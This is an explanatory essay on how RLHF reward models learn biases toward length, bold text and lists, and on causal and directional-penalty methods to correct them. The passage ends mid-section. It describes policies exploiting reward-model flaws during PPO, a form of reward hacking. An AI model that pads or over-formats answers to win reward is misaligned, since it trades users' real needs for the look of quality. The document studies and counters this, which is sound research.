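# Penalising reward-model sensitivity to length, formatting and other style features

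## Reward models and the style preferences they learn

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how good people would judge the response to be. Developers train it on records of human choices between responses. They then use its scores to train the policy, the language model that writes answers for users. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard step in building chat assistants.

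Besides quality, reward models often reward length, Markdown formatting such as bold text and bulleted lists, and a confident tone, so a policy trained on their scores learns to produce these features. One group of remedies specifies the features in advance and, during reward-model training, penalises any change in score they cause. Whether this works depends on how the scores arise and on what the available tests can detect.

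### From choices to scores

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses, and a label marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Some labels come from human annotators, and others from upvotes on question-and-answer sites or from another language model.

The usual way to get from labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, call the canonical formulation. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model sets the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ at

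$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, that means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

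Suppose the network scores one response 1.5 and its rival 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer the first is σ(1), about 0.73. If the annotator chose the first, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores towards each other more strongly than it would have pushed them apart in the first case. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69 whatever the label. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, and a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

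The loss contains no term for quality. Any property of a response that helps to predict the label will lower it.

### Two uses of the score

Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. An algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy π to maximise

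$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses the policy generates. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, normally the policy before this stage. The coefficient β controls the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

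The KL term restrains the policy but doesn't remove the incentive to exploit a flaw in the reward. The exact solution of this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.1, if a response scores 0.4 more than another only because of its style, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e⁴, about 55. Real training runs only approximate this solution, but a small, consistent style bonus can still change the policy a great deal.

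### How a slight imbalance in the data becomes a strong bias

If annotators chose the longer response in 60% of pairs, and a reward model has found no other feature that predicts the labels, it minimises its loss by scoring each longer response about 0.4 above the shorter one, because σ(0.405) = 0.6. This lowers the average loss only from 0.693 to 0.673, but the model now ranks the longer response first in every pair, although annotators did so in only 60%. Other predictive features will weaken this effect, by an amount that depends on how readily the model learns them during training.

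Researchers had noticed that the outputs of the first generation of open RLHF models grew longer after RLHF, and had largely attributed this to PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced it mainly to the reward models. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama reward models and policies on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to open questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues, with labels assigned automatically based on how the responses were prompted).

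| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of trained reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of the reward model on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Mean response length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain from PPO not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

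The correlations compare eight responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts do not inflate them. The 56% is a share of pairs and the 0.72 is a correlation, so the difference between them does not directly measure amplification. WebGPT had the mildest imbalance, the strongest correlation and the least accurate reward model, as one would expect if the network could learn little else from its pairs. Three datasets are too few to establish this, but evidence from the training runs supports it. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap on each training pair over several epochs. On most pairs the gap stayed near zero. Where it grew large, the longer response usually had the higher score, whether or not the model had ranked the pair correctly. A small set of easy, length-biased examples seems to have dominated what the network learned.

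The team balanced the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often at each length difference. The correlation fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack but only to 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy dropped by seven to nine points on all three, perhaps partly because balancing left fewer pairs to train on.

The last two rows of the table show the effect on the policy. To separate length from other features, the team sorted responses into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it barely rose, so PPO had increased the reward almost entirely by making answers longer. The team then replaced the learned reward with a formula that scored only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, policies trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD they won 64%, against 63% for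 ordinary PPO.

The judges in those comparisons were language models, which may favour long answers, but a control experiment makes this less of a concern. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer answers than the length-trained policy on both WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, respectively. Training for length under a KL penalty therefore did more than make the answers longer. The researchers suspect that the penalty blocked repetitive padding and left more descriptive text as the easiest way to lengthen answers.

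### Lists, bold text and emojis

Early work concentrated on length, which is easy to count. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, extended this work to bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. They collected responses that contained a given pattern, removed the pattern, and had several preference models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each pattern. A model unaffected by the pattern would favour the version containing it about half the time.

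FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, a widely used Bradley-Terry reward model of the period, favoured the bold version in 95.5% of pairs and the list version in 68.5%, but the emoji version in only 15%. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, favoured bold text in 89.5% of pairs and emojis in about 87%. The direction of the bias therefore differed between features and, for emojis, between models. Another group had retrained FsfairX on data designed to counter several known biases. In the retrained model, the preference for bold fell to 77.5%, but the preference for lists, which the new data did not address, rose to 84%.

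Zhang and colleagues also measured how little biased data it takes to shift a reward model's preferences. They first trained a reward model on pairs from which they had deleted every response containing a list, and it favoured the list version in 51% of test pairs. After they mixed in a further 0.7% of pairs in which the response with a list always won, that figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of biased pairs for bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

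Policies trained on the biased rewards then produced more bold text and lists than before. The effect was stronger with online methods, in which the policy keeps writing new responses for the reward model to score, than with training on a fixed batch. The researchers' explanation is that adding formatting is easier than improving content, so optimising for reward increases formatting first.

All these figures are for models from 2023 and 2024, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters. They establish the mechanism but not how strong the bias is today.

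### How researchers measure the bias

Three benchmarks recur in the experiments on style penalties and related corrections. They measure different things, so a good result on one doesn't rule out a bad result on another.

RM-Bench is the only one of the three that varies style deliberately. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, illustrate the problem with three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave the correct explanation 4.48. It gave 4.47 to a version with a single wrong word, "entanglement" for "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version with the same error. To test for this systematically, the researchers assembled prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response in detailed Markdown. GPT-4o then rewrote every response twice, first stripping the Markdown and next summarising the plain text into a concise version.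 Three styles for the correct response and three for the incorrect one make nine pairings, which fall into three splits:

| | Incorrect response: concise | Incorrect response: detailed, plain | Incorrect response: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct response: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct response: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct response: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

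On the Easy split, the correct response also has the more elaborate style, so a bias towards elaborate answers raises a reward model's accuracy. The same bias lowers accuracy on the Hard split, where the correct response has the plainer style. On the Normal split, both responses have the same style. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on every split.

Comparing accuracy across the splits is more informative than looking at any one of them. A reward model can do well on Hard simply because it gives long, formatted answers lower scores. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, used as a reward model, scored 69.4% on Hard, the highest among the twenty leading models of 2024, but only 57.5% on Easy. A correction that raises Hard accuracy but sharply lowers Easy accuracy may only have reversed the bias.

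RM-Bench cannot separate a preference for padding from a preference for information, because its short and long responses differ in how much information they contain as well as in style. Stripping Markdown leaves the wording nearly intact, but summarising cut the average correct response in the chat domain from 351 tokens to 40. The benchmark also does not cover tone, emojis or other features outside length and Markdown.

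RewardBench 2, by contrast, tests general accuracy. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and precise instruction following. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The benchmark has no matched style variants, so it cannot reveal a style bias. In this research, it serves as a check for side effects. If a style correction leaves the RewardBench 2 score unchanged, the correction has probably not damaged the reward model's broader judgement.

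Even that check predicts best-of-N results better than reinforcement learning results. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the *RewardBench 2* score and the quality of the answers selected from 16 samples. With PPO, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. Other accuracy benchmarks have the same limitation. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of PPO-trained policies, based on a handful of models (p = 0.07). *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench had become associated with worse RLHF results.

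Length-controlled AlpacaEval scores policies instead of reward models. In the original AlpacaEval, the policy under test and a fixed baseline model each answer 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge estimates which answer is better. The judge favours length, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to its verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\big(\tfrac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

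θ is the general strength of the tested model m and the baseline b, and ℓ is the length of their answers. The constant s is the standard deviation of the length differences. γ represents the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ represents how each model responds to that difficulty. Because of the hyperbolic tangent, a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting, the researchers set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, which estimates how often the tested model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

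The adjustment removes much of the reward for verbosity. The raw win rate of a GPT-4 Turbo model ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed, while the adjusted rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

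However, the adjustment corrects only for length, so the judge's other style preferences remain. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo also chose the bold version nearly nine times in ten, so a policy that replaced long answers with more heavily formatted ones could still score higher on this measure. The method also assumes that answers should be compared at equal length. If a policy wins because its answers contain more information, the regression may remove part of that advantage.

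### The position in 2026

On RM-Bench, the best reward models have moved far beyond those of 2024.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
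| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |

The first row is the top-ranked model of 2024, which did worse than guessing on the Hard split. The other three belong to a series trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models checked together. The last was also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed. Curation on this scale nearly closed the gap between the splits in the larger models, but the gap is still wide in the one-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the same data.

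The old pattern returns without such data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on an earlier public Skywork dataset. Before any correction, it scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, alongside length, among the features that reward models exploit.

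A high RM-Bench score does not guarantee neutrality either. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a length bias in all five reward models they tested, but its direction varied: an older model favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones, trained on curated data, gave correct answers to school mathematics problems lower scores when they were wordy. A penalty that assumes reward models favour length would make those newer models worse. Reward models also carry several style biases at once, so correcting one may lead a policy to exploit another, which is the subject of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

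## When length or formatting counts as a nuisance

A reward model that gives a low score to a wordy but correct solution may be biased against length, or it may have correctly learned that people dislike padding. Measuring how much length affects the score cannot distinguish between these explanations, because which one is right depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

A nuisance feature is usually defined as a property of a response that should not change its score as long as the content that matters stays the same. This definition leaves open when length or formatting counts as a nuisance, because "should not" can be read statistically, causally or normatively, and the answer in ordinary cases depends on the reading.

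### Three readings of "should not"

On the statistical reading, a feature is a nuisance if it adds no information about true quality in some body of data. The definition in *Reward Bias Substitution* is of this kind. Let R be the true quality of response y to prompt x, and let φ₁, …, φ_K be a list of measured features such as length, bold text and confidence. Feature φᵢ is spurious on the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which researchers test the model, if

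$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big],$$

and relevant otherwise. The verdict depends on the data and also on the list. If longer answers contain more facts, length counts as relevant while the list omits the number of facts, and it may become spurious once someone adds that number.

On the causal reading, a feature is a nuisance if editing it without changing the content does not affect quality. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses short food reviews to show that either reading can count a feature as a nuisance when the other does not. Suppose 70% of sentences about pizza are positive and 70% of sentences about sushi are negative. The dish then predicts the sentiment, although swapping one dish for the other never changes it. Now suppose writers praise a dish as often by negating an insult ("isn't disappointing")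 as by a plain compliment, and criticise it as often by negating a compliment as by a plain insult. Neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, yet changing either one alone reverses it.

Length can affect quality even when a dataset shows no overall link between length and preference. This can happen if extra length improves answers to hard questions and worsens answers to easy ones, and the dataset has enough of both. So when Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by length, they removed an association but did not show that length has no effect on quality.

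On the normative reading, a feature is a nuisance because someone has decided that it will not count. Even the causal literature relies on such decisions. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests as changing a property that an analyst "believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues aim to teach reward models "true" causal relationships, and explain in a footnote that "true" means what the user believes to be true.

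An exact definition therefore needs a designer to name the feature, the prompts on which it should not count, and the quality that the score should track. Write q(x, c, z) for that quality, where c is the content of the response and z its style. Style is a nuisance on a set of prompts S if

$$q(x, c, z) = q(x, c, z') \quad \text{for every } x \in S, \text{ every } c, \text{ and all } z, z'.$$

The equation has the causal form, but the choice of q and S is normative. Statistical associations are often weak evidence about whether the equation holds.

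### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the causal reading into a requirement on a predictor. Let X be a text, Y its label, and Z an attribute that should not influence predictions. Write X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z requires a predictor f to give the same output for every such version of the text:

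$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

apart from cases of probability zero. An invariant reward model gives a response the same score with and without its bold text.

This requirement is demanding because some parts of a text depend on Z and also affect the label. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer, more detailed review, and readers find the detail helpful. A predictor invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore that detail, even if the detail predicts helpfulness everywhere. If Z is length, a fully invariant reward model would give an answer no credit for anything it could include only by being longer.

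Researchers rarely have the counterfactual versions of a text. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived conditions that every invariant predictor satisfies and that researchers can check using ordinary data. The right condition depends on how the text, the attribute and the label were generated.

| How the data arose | Condition |
|---|---|
| The text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links label and attribute | f(X) ⊥ Z (marginal) |
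| The label causes the text | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y (conditional) |
| The text causes the label, and the link with the attribute comes from which examples entered the dataset | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y (conditional) |

The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The marginal condition requires scores to have the same distribution at every value of the attribute, and the conditional one requires this only among examples with the same label. The last row also assumes that, once Z is known, the part of the text that Z does not influence contains everything useful for predicting the label.

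A judge can satisfy the conditional condition and still violate the marginal one. Suppose writers are told to produce equal numbers of good and bad answers, and then put headings on 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A perfect judge of quality scores good answers 1 and bad answers 0. Its average score is 0.7 for answers with headings and 0.3 for the rest, so it violates the marginal condition even though it ignores headings. Penalising that violation would push it towards worse judgements. The conditional condition holds because every good answer scores 1 and every bad answer scores 0, with or without headings.

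In an example with the order reversed, annotators read answers and approve or reject them, and lenient annotators happen to receive more answers with headings. Headings are unrelated to substance across all answers, but among approved answers, those with headings have less substance on average because lenient annotators approve more weak ones. A model that scores only substance therefore satisfies the marginal condition but fails the conditional one.

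Choosing the wrong penalty did measurable harm in experiments with BERT, a small pretrained language model, on Amazon reviews. In one test, the label was the star rating, which caused the text because reviewers wrote to explain their ratings. The researchers attached a meaningless suffix to "the" and "a" so that these words correlated with the rating. After training with the conditional penalty, switching the suffixes changed 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and stronger marginal penalties achieved invariance but with very low accuracy. In another test, the model predicted whether a product had a clothing tag, and the attribute it was meant to ignore was the review's sentiment. The marginal penalty made these predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives than using no penalty did.

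Even the right marginal condition is necessary but not sufficient. A reward model could score code answers 1 with bold text and 0 without, and chat answers the other way round. If half the answers are code and bold is equally common in both halves, scores have the same distribution with bold as without, so the marginal condition holds even though adding or removing bold changes every score.

### Which structure fits preference labels

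An annotator normally reads two responses and then chooses, so the text causes the label. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) formalises this by treating the prompt and the two responses as a treatment and the choice as its outcome. Wang and colleagues also draw an arrow from the text to the label, and they add one directly from the style attribute to the label to represent annotators' bias. They derive the marginal condition from this diagram. It still holds with the extra arrow, because content that style does not affect is independent of style until one conditions on the label. They also tried a variant that imposes independence separately among chosen and rejected responses. They justified it on practical grounds, that a policy should learn to produce the chosen kind, rather than deriving it from the diagram.

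Not every preference dataset has this structure. In RLCD, one of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the prompts used to generate the responses determined the labels before the text existed. The label therefore causes the text, which suggests that the condition to enforce is the conditional one. Balancing a dataset by length creates the structure in the table's last row, because whether a pair is kept depends on both its label and its length. No single condition is correct for a dataset that mixes human-labelled, synthetic and filtered pairs.

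When users write their own prompts, a hidden trait can influence both the answers they receive and the answers they prefer. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask niche questions, receive long answers full of jargon, and prefer such detail because of their profession. Laypeople ask simpler questions and want simpler answers. A model trained on the pooled data cannot separate a general preference for detail from the preferences of the people who happened to receive it. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would break the link between profession and prompt, but the two groups' tastes would still differ.

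A harder problem is that both conditions require the content unaffected by style to be statistically unrelated to style, except through the label. Veitch and colleagues call the restrictive causal structures the main limitation of their method and warn that it discards more information than it should when this requirement is not met. The requirement probably fails often in preference data, because a capable language model tends to write answers that are both more accurate and better formatted, which makes its ability a common cause of accuracy and style. A perfect judge of accuracy would then score formatted answers higher on average, and a marginal penalty would count this against it. Conditioning on the label helps only partly, because "chosen" means better than one particular rival, so a poor response can be chosen over a worse one.

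For these reasons, penalties that enforce independence between style and reward are approximations in this setting, however carefully a developer picks the condition.

### Long because complete

Length is the hardest feature to classify because longer responses usually contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) propose splitting the quality that a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency, lack of toxicity and similar properties that do not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they measure as conditional entropy, roughly the variety of its text given the instruction. They assume that perceived quality increases with the sum of the two.

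They tested this by prompting GPT-4 for altered answers and having it compare them with its ordinary ones. Repeating an answer three times added no information, and the repeated version won less than half the time. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details had about the same information mass as the ordinary ones and also lost clearly. When desirability was not altered, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. The judge therefore did not reward length as such. The repetition test was an easy one, though, because repeating an answer three times creates an obvious defect that skilful padding does not.

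Hu and colleagues also used human judges. The table gives the share of comparisons that each kind of GPT-4 answer won. The length-adjusted column uses the regression from length-controlled AlpacaEval. In the last column, each answer was compared with a reference answer from the same 200-word length band.

| Prompt given to GPT-4 | People | GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 judge, length-adjusted | People, length-matched reference |
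|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

People preferred the longer answers almost as strongly as the judge did. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable, because the adjusted figures differ from people's verdicts by 7 to 24 points. But the adjustment estimates how answers would fare at equal length, so it should be compared with people's length-matched verdicts, where the gap is 2 to 10 points. The largest remaining gap, on the last row, is what one would expect if the regression removes credit for useful information as well as for length.

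The same study's results complicate a common way of diagnosing reward models. Ten public reward models gave concise answers an average score of 1.16, ordinary answers 3.23 and detailed answers 4.09, and every model scored detailed answers highest and concise answers lowest. People ranked the three kinds in the same order, and the paper says the detailed answers contained more information, so the ranking alone does not establish length bias, although the paper presents it as such. Establishing bias would require showing that the scores rise by more than the extra information warrants.

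The split does not provide that test by itself. Entropy rises with word count in these data and does not measure usefulness, and GPT-4 both wrote the reference answers and served as the automatic judge. Still, the split shows that a length correction should hold the answer's content fixed, which removing a repeated sentence does but removing a relevant caveat does not.

### Requested lists, padded sums and popular headings

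When a user asks for a numbered list of steps, the list is formatting, but it is also part of what makes a response correct. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to separate such cases. The probability of necessity is the chance that a label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. If the label is the sentiment of a film review, the director's name scores low on both. The word "not" is often necessary for judging that one sentence contradicts another, but it is rarely sufficient.

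A requested list resembles the word "not" in that it is necessary but not sufficient. Deleting the list spoils the response, but adding one to a wrong answer does not make it good. Invariance is the right goal for features that are neither necessary nor sufficient, but the wrong goal for a requested list. Joshi and colleagues examined methods that erase a feature from a model's internal representation and found that erasing necessary features significantly reduced performance. The defect to correct in such cases is relying on the feature alone, for instance by rewarding any list regardless of its contents.

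Many features have effects that vary with the prompt in a more gradual way. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate this with conciseness, whose best level is higher for summaries than for creative writing. In simplified form, quality as a function of conciseness z might be

$$q(z) = -\beta\,(z - \gamma_{\text{task}})^2, \qquad \beta > 0,$$

where γ is the best level for the task. The slope is −2β(z − γ), which is zero only at that level, positive below it and negative above it. A rule that the score must never respond to length would be wrong for almost every response, and so would a rule that shorter is better.

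Whether padding around a correct answer is a nuisance depends on what the score should measure. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 6 and writes three paragraphs about multiplication before giving 102. If the score should measure correctness, the paragraphs are a nuisance and should not affect it. If it should measure how well the response serves the user, they should lower it, because they waste the reader's time. Fein and colleagues reported newer reward models that give wordy mathematics lower scores. That penalty is a bias if only correctness should count, but if the score should reflect service to the user, it may be appropriate, or justified but too large.

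The hardest case is when annotators prefer an answer with headings even after carefully comparing it with an otherwise identical one. Headings are then both associated with their satisfaction and a cause of it, so if satisfaction is the goal, headings are not a nuisance in either the statistical or the causal sense. A developer may still exclude them, perhaps because the product displays plain text or because optimisation would turn a slight preference for headings into heavy use of them. That choice is defensible, but it overrides a preference rather than correcting an error in recording one. The developer also has to decide whose preferences count, since annotators and users may have different tastes.

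### Why preference data cannot settle the question

These cases suggest a general argument, which *Reward Bias Substitution* states in terms of identifiability, meaning whether data could determine an answer even in principle.

1. Training on preferences uses texts and choices. At most, these fix the differences in score between responses to the same prompt.
2. In the available data, style features occur together with relevant ones. Long, complete answers are common, and long, empty ones are rarer.
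3. Rewards that disagree only about rare or missing combinations fit the recorded choices about equally well.
4. Even if every combination occurred, the choices would show only what annotators preferred. They would not show whether a preference caused by style was a mistake.
5. Preference data alone therefore cannot determine whether a feature is spurious or relevant.

The third step can be illustrated with an example in which completeness and length are scored in the same units and are equal for every answer in the training pairs. A reward that counts only completeness then predicts the same choices as a reward that counts only length. The two rewards disagree, however, when a padded answer with completeness 1 and length 3 is compared with a tighter answer that scores 2 on both. The completeness reward predicts that people prefer the tighter answer with probability σ(1), about 0.73, while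 the length reward gives the same probability to the padded one. Held-out pairs from the same source cannot reveal this difference. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term reward misidentification for the resulting failure, in which the learned reward has a low test error but optimising it produces behaviour that is poor under the true reward.

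The second premise is a matter of degree. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that a model can in principle predict preferences for unseen texts if every combination of the underlying features has some chance of occurring and other assumptions hold, such as the absence of hidden common causes. Perfect correlation between features violates the first condition, but strong, imperfect correlation only means that the model learns slowly and needs a lot of data. Length and preference are far from perfectly correlated in real datasets, so for measured features, more varied data can help considerably in separating length from completeness.

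Some combinations cannot occur at all, however. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the example of a very short response with many exclamation marks, since length limits how many a response can contain. And no amount of data can address the fourth premise, because it concerns the authority of the labels.

Edited pairs are the most direct reply. If a tool removes the bold text from a response and leaves the words alone, the new pair contains the combination that was missing. This answers the second premise to the extent that the rewriting is accurate, which is doubtful for length. Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into its true counterpart of length 50. Editing does not answer the fourth premise, because someone still has to label the new pair. If annotators choose the bold version, this confirms that bold influences them. A developer who labels the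 pair a tie has decided that this influence should not count.

Verifiable answers provide a stronger but limited objection to the fourth premise. A calculation has a correct result and a program passes or fails its tests, whatever annotators think of the formatting, so researchers can check whether a reward model ranks a plain correct answer above an elaborate wrong one. The check covers only correctness, not how much explanation a correct proof needs. Developers rely on learned rewards for advice, essays and most conversation because no such check exists for those tasks.

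The remaining reply is for the developer to write an explicit policy that headings earn no reward unless the user asks for them or the material needs them. The developer then accepts the argument's conclusion and supplies the missing judgement from outside the data. Eisenstein argues that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without such domain knowledge, and Veitch and colleagues likewise leave each analyst to judge what is spurious for the use at hand. The policy can be mistaken, and a penalty based on it will then lower quality while appearing to work. Stating the policy at least allows others to test whether a correction implements it.

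I think the argument shows that preference labels alone can't establish that a style feature is spurious. It is not an objection to correcting for style.

### The label-preserving condition

The theory behind directional penalties needs such a judgement too, in the form of an assumption about labels. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, models a nuisance as a random displacement n of the input x, such as noise, a change of domain or a rewrite in another style. The nuisance is label-preserving if

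$$p(y \mid x + n) = p(y \mid x)$$

for almost every input and displacement. In words, moving the input in this way must not change the probability of any label. Rotating a photograph of a cat slightly meets the condition. Rajput places outside the theory those datasets in which the supposed nuisance predicts the label, such as Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours correlate with their classes.

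Preference labels that depend on style violate this condition. Suppose two equally good responses are each chosen half the time, and adding bold text to one raises its share to 60%. The bold text has changed p(y | x), so it is part of the signal for the recorded label. The best fit to these choices needs a score gap, as it does when annotators choose the longer response in 60% of pairs, and a penalty that removes the gap raises the training loss. Rajput proves more generally that penalising sensitivity along a direction on which the label depends makes the model worse at its training task. One of the failures he predicts for alignment methods occurs when the preference signal lies along the style direction.

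A developer can restore the condition by defining y as the designer's quality q instead of the recorded choice, because bolding text by definition leaves q unchanged. The recorded choices then become error-prone measurements of y, biased towards bold text, and the theory no longer describes training on them directly. Alternatively, the developer can add edited pairs labelled as ties, which brings the training labels closer to meeting the condition.

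Accuracy on held-out human choices is an ambiguous measure of success. A reward model that follows the designer's rule on style will mispredict some of the choices that style decided, and this alone will lower its accuracy. Singhal and colleagues lost seven to nine points of accuracy by balancing their data. Part of that loss may have this cause, and part may come from the model getting worse at judging responses. Separating the two requires labels that style did not influence.

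## Penalising the reward's sensitivity along a chosen direction

A directional penalty makes a reward model less sensitive to features that the developer has decided should not affect the score, such as headings or extra length. During training, it measures how much the score changes for a small step along a nuisance direction, a vector along which the unwanted feature varies, and adds the square of that change to the loss.

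### From derivatives to a penalty

Let the vector h stand for a prompt and response inside the network, for instance as the activations in one layer, and let r(h) be the score. The Jacobian of a function is the table of its partial derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. A reward has only one output, so its Jacobian is a single row:

$$J(h) = \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial h_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial r}{\partial h_d}\right).$$

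For a unit vector u, the product J(h)u is the directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes as h moves along u. If u is the length direction and J(h)u = 0.6, a step of 0.1 along u raises the score by about 0.06.

A reward that falls with length is as wrong as one that rises with it, so the penalty squares the derivative. For several directions u₁, …, u_k with weights a₁, …, a_k, the total is

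$$\sum_i a_i\,\big(J u_i\big)^2 = \mathrm{Tr}\big(J^\top J\,\Sigma'\big), \qquad \Sigma' = \sum_i a_i\,u_i u_i^\top.$$

The trace Tr, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is just a compact way to write the weighted sum on the left. The matrix Σ′ records which directions the penalty covers and how heavily. Averaging over the training responses and adding the result to the preference loss gives the full objective:

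$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{Tr}\big(J^\top J\,\Sigma'\big)\big].$$

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Σ′ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the penalty is isotropic, meaning it applies equally in all directions.

Rajput applies this formula to the representation, the vector from which the network's last part computes its output, rather than to the output itself. If that last part can magnify a change by at most a factor L, a style edit that moves the representation by a distance D changes the score by at most L × D. Limiting D therefore limits the change in score, but it is stricter than necessary, because a network can represent style without using it in the score. Also, halving the representation and doubling the weights applied to it cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any score. A penalty on the score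 itself avoids this problem, because shrinking the scores to reduce the penalty makes the model fit the recorded choices less well.

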